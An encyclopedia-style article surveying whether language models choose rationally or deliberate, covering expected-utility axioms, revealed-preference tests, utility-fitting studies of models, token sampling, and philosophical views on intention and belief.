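# Whether generative AI systems exhibit rational choice or deliberative reasoning

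## What rational choice and deliberation mean, and how a language model produces an answer

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images or code in response to a request. The most widely used run on language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. People now delegate decisions as well as writing to these systems. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives the example of Robinhood, a trading platform that lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated brokerage accounts.

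Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether generative AI systems make rational choices and whether they deliberate first. They disagree partly about how the systems behave and what happens inside them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the words mean. An economist who calls a system's choice rational and a philosopher who denies that the system chose anything may agree on all the facts.

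### One gamble, four questions

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pick between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The assistant writes a short paragraph. It multiplies 0.1 by $100 to get an expected value of $10 (the average payoff over many such gambles), notes that $10 is more than $5, and takes the gamble. One can ask four separate things about this episode:

- Is the choice consistent with the assistant's other choices?
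- Do good reasons support it?
- Did the reasons in the paragraph produce it?
- Is there an agent here whose choice it is?

Consistency can be judged only from a pattern of choices. Marks and Vollberg gave nine models a series of choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Five of the nine took the gamble on 94.3–99.9% of the trials where it had the higher expected value, and on no more than 10% of the trials where it had the lower. But GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 53.6% of the trials where it had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, even when the gamble had the higher expected value. When the two options had equal expected value, most models took the sure amount.

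A consistent choice can still be a bad one. If the $5 is the user's bus fare home, an assistant that always takes the gamble is consistent, but it leaves the user stranded nine times out of ten. Marks and Vollberg make the related point that people do not experience gains and losses in proportion to their size, so an agent that maximises expected returns will take risks that its users find unacceptable.

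A person can decide first and find the reasons afterwards, and the text a model writes before its answer could likewise be a by-product of a decision already made. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides some evidence on the timing by locating the point in the written reasoning after which the model's preferred action no longer changed. That point typically fell around the middle of the text, after an average of six switches between actions. The share of sentences describing the situation fell from 68% before that point to 29% after it, and words to do with checking became almost four times as frequent. Much of the text therefore comes too late to have caused the decision, though it may have confirmed it. The earlier text was written while the decision was still open, but timing alone does not show that it caused the switches.

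Agency is a different kind of question, because a spreadsheet can compare $10 with $5 and return the larger figure, yet nobody credits it with a choice. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes acting from merely causing something with two human cases. A person who deliberately deceives someone has acted and can answer for the act, whereas a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not acted in that sense, although the harm came from their body. Experiments on choice behaviour do little to show whether a language model acts in this sense, because people who agree on how the model behaves disagree on what acting requires.

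### Rational choice

Economists and decision theorists call choice rational when it satisfies certain consistency conditions. The best known is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who meets all the conditions can be described as maximising a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the chooser always picks the option with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

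Under this definition, two assistants can choose differently in the $100 gamble and both be rational. If an assistant's utility is the number of dollars, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the sure $5 is worth 5, so it gambles. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the sure $5 about 2.24, so it takes the $5. An assistant would not be choosing rationally if it took the gamble over a sure $5, $5 over $3, and then a sure $3 over the same gamble, because no assignment of utilities fits all three choices.

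*Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* (Cambridge University Press) gives a blunter example. On this account, a man who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Rational choice in this sense therefore concerns whether preferences are consistent and has very little to do with whether there are good reasons for them.

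The word "preference" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, many economists treat a preference as a summary of what someone chooses or would choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists treat it as a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice. A researcher can establish a language model's preferences in the economists' sense from its outputs alone, but in the philosophers' sense the outputs are evidence of a judgement that the model may or may not make. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the two readings to two lines of thought that have converged on the same mathematics, one about how a person ought to act and the other about what actions reveal of the actor's mental states. Studies of language models draw on both, so a finding that a model "has a utility function" can mean either that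 its choices fit a formula or that it values some outcomes over others.

### Deliberation, practical reason and intention

Deliberation is the process of weighing considerations for and against the options and settling on one because of those considerations. Deliberation and rational choice can each occur without the other.

A system can choose rationally without deliberating. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of risky choices by 20 language models, compares each model with *economicus*, an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. *Economicus* is perfectly consistent, but it is only a formula and weighs no considerations. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, came very close to it, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, which are not trained to do this,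 the correlation stayed below 0.5, and their choices shifted with the order of the options, the wording in terms of gains or losses, and the kind of explanation requested. The reasoning models' closeness to *economicus* is good evidence that they are consistent on these gambles, but it is not by itself evidence that they deliberate, because a formula can make the same choices without deliberating.

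Deliberation can also produce preferences that no utility function can describe. In a variation on an example from the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, a careful car buyer prefers a blue car to a red one when thinking mainly about speed, a green car to the blue one when thinking about safety, and the red car to the green one because of how they look. The buyer has a sensible reason for each preference, but together the preferences form a circle. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with such a buyer, and whether or not they are right, the buyer has deliberated about each comparison.

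Deliberation about what to do belongs to practical reason, which philosophers contrast with theoretical reason, or reasoning about what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry distinguishes the two partly by their results, since theoretical reasoning changes a person's beliefs and practical reasoning changes their intentions. Most of the assistant's paragraph about the gamble is theoretical. It is a matter of fact that 10% of $100 is $10 and that $10 is more than $5. Only the step to taking the gamble is practical, and it depends on more expected money being worth pursuing here, which the arithmetic does not establish.

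The practical step can also fail. A person may judge that they should go back to work on a conference paper but keep reading a mystery novel for another hour. They have deliberated and reached a conclusion, but haven't formed the matching intention. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. A language model that writes three sentences in favour of the gamble and then outputs the sure $5 looks similar from outside. The model may have failed to act on its own judgement, or the sentences and the answer may never have been connected. Which description fits depends on whether the model has intentions at all, so "intention" needs a definition.

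An intention, unlike a desire, is a commitment. As Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention*, a person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that there is no time for both. Intending both with that knowledge would be irrational, because intentions are parts of plans. People use plans to coordinate what they do over time and with each other, and a plan that cannot be carried out does not help them do this.

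On Bratman's account, an intention involves a commitment that even the strongest desire lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) explains that a person who forms an intention tends to keep it without reconsidering, and reasons from it about how to carry it out. Someone who intends to travel to a meeting by train looks up trains and doesn't keep comparing them with flights. Bratman also points out that people can settle on one of several options that attract them equally. A person can decide between a sure $10 and a 10% chance of $100 even though the two have the same expected value.

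If a language model has intentions in Bratman's sense, what it settles on early in a task should persist, shape the later steps, and rule out conflicting plans. Researchers can look for these signs in tasks with several steps, but not in a single answer to a single gamble.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step builds the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the user's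 question and everything the model has already written.

The network itself computes raw scores, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If u_i is the score of token i, then

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ at 1 the formula gives the probabilities above. A lower temperature favours the leading token, and a higher one evens the tokens out, as in these figures from Jurafsky and Martin:

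| Token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The software can pick the token in two basic ways. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same continuation. In sampling, it draws a token at random, with tokens weighted by their probabilities. Most systems sample because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive.

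In the $100 gamble, suppose that after the paragraph on expected values, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the token for the gamble and 0.1 to the token for the sure $5. At a temperature of 1, one in ten runs that reach this point ends with the $5. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the gamble rises to about 0.99, so the same network looks far more decisive. How consistent a model appears therefore depends in part on a setting outside the network that the operator controls. It is also unclear whether the model's choice is the single draw or the 90:10 tendency behind it. Researchers mostly study the tendency. Ge and colleagues, for example, put each question to each model ten times at a temperature of 1 and recorded how often it picked each option.

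The scores come from training, which for current models has four stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so a confident mistake brings a large penalty. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

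Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant in three stages. The first, instruction tuning, trains the model further on example requests paired with suitable responses. In the second, preference alignment, people or another language model mark the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like the better one more probable. The third is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, for example in mathematics, logic or law. The model attempts a problem, the answer is checked, and training strengthens whatever made correct attempts likely.

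Models that have gone through this last stage are called reasoning models. They produce written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before the answer. A network does a fixed amount of work for each token, and Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that written steps let a model solve problems that require more operations in sequence than a single pass through the network can perform. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the paragraph about expected values can influence the final choice, though it may not do so in a given case. A reward for correct answers favours any text that leads to them, whether or not a human reader would find the real grounds for the answer in that text.

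Developers can also connect a language model to tools, and they usually call the combination an agent. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as a web search or an order to buy shares. It carries out each command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again, so one request can lead to hundreds of steps. Agents are the natural place to look for intentions, because researchers can check whether an early decision to sell a holding constrains what the system does twenty steps later. The word "agent" here refers to a way of building software, so it does not settle whether anyone is there to make the choice.

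Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or choose because it only predicts tokens. The inference fails because post-training optimises the network for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Likewise, developers may say they train a network "to reason", but that description of the training is not evidence that the network reasons.

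### The main positions and where they part

By the economist's definition, a model chooses rationally to the extent that its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function, regardless of the process that produces them. Other writers hold that models act on beliefs, goals and intentions. Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, argue that one cannot accept the everyday observation that a model answers questions while denying that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Dung treats agency as a matter of degree and holds that language models have a little of it. Keshet denies that they choose or deliberate, arguing that a random draw from learned probabilities makes the output vary without making the model its author, and that any reasoning the model writes out is more text produced the same way. Philosophers in the traditions of Kant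 and Aristotle ask what is required for a will, meaning a capacity to determine one's own actions by reasons or principles that one grasps, and good answers alone do not show that a model has that capacity.

These positions differ on four points, and there is now evidence on each. One is whether a network learns rules or only patterns. A model that has learned to multiply the chance by the prize can handle any chance and any prize, but a model that has only learned patterns from many textbook gambles will go wrong on unfamiliar ones. Another is whether a model's choices reflect a stable set of preferences, since a utility function fitted to one set of questions means little if rewording those questions produces a different function.

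The third disagreement is about whether a model's written reasoning produces its decision. If it does, the model is at least doing something with the outward structure of deliberation. If the decision comes first, the text is closer to a justification written afterward. The last disagreement is about what a model's performance proves. A model can reach correct answers through shallow regularities in its training data, and it can fail an easy question for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so neither a difficult proof nor a silly mistake is clear evidence on its own.

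## The case that models choose rationally in the economist's sense

By the economist's standard, a system chooses rationally if some utility function fits its choices. The system need not know the function, calculate with it or want anything in the everyday sense.

This standard is attractive partly because outsiders can apply it. It rests on representation theorems, which are proofs that choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if they fit some utility function. The conditions concern only choices, so a researcher can check them from a model's answers alone, as Andrews (2026) emphasises in *Revealed Rationality*. The standard also matters in practice because, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, someone who delegates decisions to a model cannot say in advance how to settle every trade-off. The model's own pattern of choice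 settles the rest, and the client bears the consequences if that pattern is incoherent.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard conditions for choices that involve chance. The options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure $20 is a lottery with one outcome. Write L ≽ M if the chooser likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if the chooser strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M if the chooser is indifferent. The expression αL + (1−α)N stands for a lottery that yields L with probability α and N otherwise. The axioms are:

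- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The chooser can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability α between 0 and 1 such that M ∼ αL + (1−α)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any N and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≽ αM + (1−α)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change their order.

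For prizes of $30, $20 and $10, continuity requires some chance of $30, with $10 otherwise, that the chooser finds exactly as good as a sure $20. That chance is 50% if utility is the number of dollars, and (√20 − √10) / (√30 − √10), or about 57%, if utility is the square root of that number. Independence requires that someone who prefers $30 to $20 also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

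Together the four axioms imply that there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ p_i u(x_i) ≥ Σ q_i u(x_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome x_i. The implication also runs the other way, so anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four. The choices determine u except for its zero point and its unit, much as one can measure the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

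The usual argument that a chooser should obey the transitivity axiom is the money pump. The assistant described earlier prefers a 10% chance of $100 to a sure $5, $5 to $3, and $3 to the same gamble. Suppose it holds a ticket for the gamble, and each preference is strong enough that it would pay 10 cents to swap. A trader offers it a $3 ticket for the gamble and 10 cents, then a $5 ticket for the $3 ticket and 10 cents, and finally the gamble for the $5 ticket and 10 cents. The assistant ends up with its original ticket and 30 cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

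Chadwick and colleagues (2025), whose work Andrews cites, actually constructed money pumps against language models. But a chooser that remembers its earlier trades, or foresees the third one, can refuse to trade. A preference cycle therefore makes a chooser exploitable if it considers each trade on its own, as many automated agents may do.

### Reading preferences off purchases

Nobody can ask a model about every possible pair of lotteries, and some axioms, such as continuity, cannot be tested on a finite list of options. Economists therefore also work from purchases made at known prices, an approach called revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this approach from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

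Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On the first day apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On the second day apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day the other basket would have cost only $8. On the first day, then, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more fruit. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, choosing the first basket implies that it is strictly better for the shopper. By the same reasoning, the second day's purchase implies that the second basket is strictly better, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

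Afriat's theorem extends this check to any finite number of purchases. A utility function that rises with quantity fits the data if and only if the data satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The axiom rules out buying one basket when another, already revealed to be at least as good by some chain of purchases, would have cost less than the shopper spent. An equivalent test is to look for a number u_t for each purchase t, and a positive number λ_t for the value of an extra dollar at that point, such that for every pair of purchases

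u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

For the shopper, this gives u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how close a shopper comes to being consistent. One multiplies every budget by a fraction e and counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than the reduced budget. The score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here the rejected basket cost $8 out of $10 on both days, so the contradiction lasts as long as e is above 0.8, and the shopper scores 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a pair of choices that fully passes the consistency test because neither option was affordable when the chooser took the other. If the shopper had bought 4 apples and 3 oranges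 on the first day and 3 apples and 4 oranges on the second, each basket would have cost $10 on the day it was bought and $11 on the other day, and the score would be 1.

Language models have done very well on this test. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four settings (risk, time, sharing with others, and food). According to Andrews, its average score was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. But the test was lenient, because each task involved only two goods and there were fairly few budgets. With the two budgets above, someone who picked a point on each budget line at random would contradict themselves only one time in nine. Adding goods and budgets makes passing by luck much less likely, and this is practical with a model because, unlike a human volunteer, it can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

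### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and an exact test would count many of these differences as contradictions. Random utility models allow for this variation by treating the utility of an option as a fixed average plus a random part that changes from one choice to the next.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a model of this kind to 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because these make 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones. They then asked each language model which state in a pair it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair was presented in both orders, and the answers were combined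 into a probability of preferring one state to the other.

They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome o follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and y a mean of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.32. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, so P = Φ(1), or about 0.84. If a third outcome z has a mean of −0.4 and the same variance, the language model should pick y over z 84% of the time and x over z about 98% of the time. Researchers can check that last figure against choices they left out of the fit. And since P is above one half only when μ(x) is above μ(y), no choice of means and variances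 fits a model that usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. As models grew, the fitted utilities also more accurately predicted choices left out of the fitting.

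The researchers then tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility. They treated each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, as one more outcome, fitted a utility to it, and compared that with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. The result without stated probabilities is stronger evidence, because a model cannot produce it by plugging given numbers into a formula.

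The evidence on open-ended questions is weaker. When asked questions such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, a large model named the option with its highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Pooling the two orders also assumes that a model that always answers "A" is perfectly indifferent. One could equally well say it has no preference between the outcomes at all, only a habit of picking the first.

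The accuracy is also high for models newer than those of early 2025. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of left-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%, although the study also found that such preferences can fail to work as incentives. The wider claim that coherent values emerge with scale is still disputed because later stress tests found considerable incoherence.

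Buchanan and Foster show that random utility exactly describes how a language model picks when it answers with a single token. Sampling from the network's scores at temperature τ is mathematically equivalent to adding τ times a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the token with the highest total. Economists have used this same random utility model since the 1970s to analyse people's choices. They have to infer people's utilities, but they can read an open language model's scores directly.

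The equivalence holds for any network, though, including an untrained one. Within one prompt every option has a single score, and single numbers cannot form a cycle. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested consistency across prompts. They offered twelve models investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The results for five of the models show the range:

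| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

All three scores run from 0 to 1. The first is the share of triples in which the third comparison is consistent with the other two. The second is 1 if a model splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios and 0 if it always picks the same label. The third is 1 if adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the original two unchanged.

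All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk every time, and most ranked portfolios with almost no cycles. The low scores in the other columns matter less than they seem to, because an investor loses nothing when a model picks the first of two identical portfolios, and a shift in the odds changes the decision only when two options are close. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's preferences are fairly stable in order but not in strength.

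They also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in percent and R is μ² plus the squared standard deviation. The estimates imply different choices between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% and one with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. For Qwen 3 (8B), with β at about 0.003, the utilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so it would choose the riskier portfolio. Ministral 3 would choose the safer one, because its β of about 0.011 gives utilities of −1.4 and 1.0. A client's portfolio could therefore be very different depending on the model.

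### Testing the axioms one by one

A good overall fit can hide a violation of one axiom. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms separately and scored each model by the share of tests it passed. For completeness, they asked questions such as whether the model would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then repeated them with the options swapped. A model failed if it would not decide or if its answer changed with the order. For transitivity, they took sets of three options and asked about all three pairs in each. Some sets were about money and others about moral choices, such as lying to save a life.

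The continuity test offered the model a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser should switch to the gamble once and stay there. The independence test checked whether a preference survived when the researchers mixed the same third lottery into both options. In both tests, the researchers told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model could pass by doing the arithmetic correctly, so the results show more about whether it can pursue a given goal consistently than about whether it has preferences of its own.

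Models passed more of the tests when they wrote out their reasoning first, and this held across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume coherent preferences when analysing models that answer without written reasoning, because those models often fail even the basic requirements. The improvement does not show that the reasoning produced each choice, which would take other kinds of evidence. Under the economist's standard, only the final choice counts, whatever reasoning came before it. In one transcript, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that as an AI it could not receive money, concluded that the right answer was probably "Indifferent", and then answered $30.

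Most of the later experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Nobody told it to maximise money in these experiments, but it almost always took the sure amount when the gamble's expected value was lower, and the gamble when its expected value was higher. The fitted utility of money was close to a straight line, and the model took stated probabilities almost at face value, whereas people tend to distort them.

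Some of its other choices do not fit expected utility. It strongly favoured a known 50% chance of winning over an unknown chance with the same expected value, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mix. Someone who prefers to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins is acting as if red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the second, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Andrews notes that some people might regard such caution as desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, and theorists have developed weaker sets of axioms that permit it.

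The other anomaly is harder to defend. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, setting selling prices below its buying prices, and other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. If a model will sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10, a trader gains $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them norms of fair pricing that keep them from bargaining in their own interest.

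### Choices that fit a model's own estimates

In all these experiments the researchers described the options. Often, though, a model must also estimate how likely an action is to succeed, so a bad result can come from a bad estimate rather than an irrational choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) separated estimates from choices by recording both. They offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

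If p is the chance of success, accepting brings p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a chooser who cares only about expected money accepts when p is above 50%. A more cautious chooser sets a higher threshold, which may depend on how much it has already won or lost. Barkan and colleagues estimated the best-fitting threshold for each model at each level of profit, and found that these thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions.

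They could then work out a utility function from the thresholds, because a chooser at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts contracts only when its stated chance of success is above 70%. If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $1 is 1, indifference means 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0. So u(−1) is about −2.33, and losing a dollar is more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. Every model was averse to risk, and its recovered utility rose with profit, as it should.

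The models were also overconfident. They kept estimating their average chance of success at above 50% even after failing half the contracts they accepted, so decisions that were reasonable given their estimates were poor given their actual success rate. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit overall. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts and did better, although it became only slightly less overconfident.

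This is useful evidence for the economist's position, but the test was fairly easy to pass. A model that accepted every contract would fit a threshold of zero perfectly. The models also had to write the estimate just before the decision, with longer reasoning switched off, so the number was already in the text when they made it. In other decision tasks, Andrews, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

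### Rationality as a test and a training target

Andrews proposes using the theorems as a general method for evaluating models and possibly for training them. A researcher generates choice problems, collects the model's answers, and computes a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent. No one has to supply correct answers. The shopper who scored 0.8 would receive a penalty of 0.2.

The same method works for beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it bought both, it would spend $1.10 and receive exactly $1 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every such guaranteed loss if and only if it is coherent, so the penalty can be the largest loss an opponent could guarantee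 per dollar of total stakes. Here the penalty is 5 cents, because the model loses 10 cents on two $1 tickets. A third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks beliefs and preferences together. Andrews found no earlier study that had applied it to language models.

Unlike a list of separate checks, this test is complete, so if a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational in the relevant sense. Andrews adds that researchers should keep the model in one role within each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing a shopper. Andrews also says they should describe the same problem in several ways and count any contradictions between the answers.

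Training on these penalties could make a model more coherent without improving its goals. It would also make the model's consistency on such problems weaker evidence that it had settled preferences before the training. This is a problem for anyone who takes choices that fit a utility function as a sign of underlying values, but not for an economist who requires only that the choices fit.

### Can a utility function fit anything?

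Critics object that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. By that reasoning, a stone lying on a path is rational too. Even the cycle in the money pump disappears if $3 offered against a gamble and $3 offered against $5 count as different outcomes, and likewise for the other options. No outcome then appears twice, so the choices cannot contradict each other.

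The objection holds for a single choice, and for any set of choices that a researcher can redescribe afterwards. It does not apply when researchers decide beforehand which options count as the same and then offer them in several combinations. Choices can then contradict each other, as they did in just two shopping trips. Claude 4.5 Haiku failed about one in seven of Buchanan and Foster's transitivity tests, and no model they studied was fully consistent when they added an irrelevant portfolio. Predictions can also fail, because a utility function fitted to choices made by coin flip would correctly predict about half of the left-out choices, not 94%.

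Deciding which options count as the same requires a judgement about what a sensible chooser may care about. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one, but will take the medium one when a large slice is also available. These choices are consistent if being the largest slice available counts as part of the outcome, even though adding an irrelevant option seems to have reversed the guest's preference. Few people would accept a similar justification for a model that prefers whichever portfolio is listed first.

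Passing such a test also doesn't show which utility function the model has, because many functions fit the same finite set of choices and can rank untested options differently. Rawat adds that the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. He recommends using the tests to diagnose a particular trained system rather than as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

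## The case that models act on beliefs, goals and intentions

A utility function fitted to a model's choices describes them without explaining them. Some philosophers think the choices can be explained with folk psychology, the familiar practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. In the same way, an assistant might take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5 because it aims to get the user as much money as possible and represents the gamble as worth $10.

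People who attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to language models disagree about what a system needs in order to have them. Some look only at patterns of behaviour, while others look for suitable states inside the network. Still others set a modest standard for agency and treat whether a system has desires as a separate question.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's parts and the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what its makers built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but can predict that it will move its queen out of danger.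 Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all that having them means.

Views of this type are called interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that on such views beliefs and desires are attributed together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. A single action therefore reveals neither, since an assistant that takes a sure $5 over a chance of $100 may dislike risk or may believe that the chance is only 1%. An interpreter has to find the combination of beliefs and desires that makes sense of the assistant's behaviour across many situations.

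Goldstein and Levinstein consider experiments with games and the work of coding agents. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. That could reflect an understanding of the other player's position, but the record of the earlier round might also have changed the output without any such understanding.

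Coding agents are a better case for the interpretationist. They break a large task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their approach when a test fails. A programmer can often predict an agent's next step by supposing that it wants the tests to pass and that it believes the fault is in a particular file. Nobody can predict it by inspecting the network's billions of weights.

### From answering a question to having beliefs

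Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a stronger conclusion without relying on a theory of what beliefs are. Their argument has three steps:

- **Observation.** A user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it answers. People recognise answers by the same everyday practice they use with one another. The practice is generally reliable, so it gives them an initial justification for saying that ChatGPT answered.
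- **Holism.** Answering a question presupposes other mental states. An answerer understands the question, has beliefs about the subject and intends to reply.
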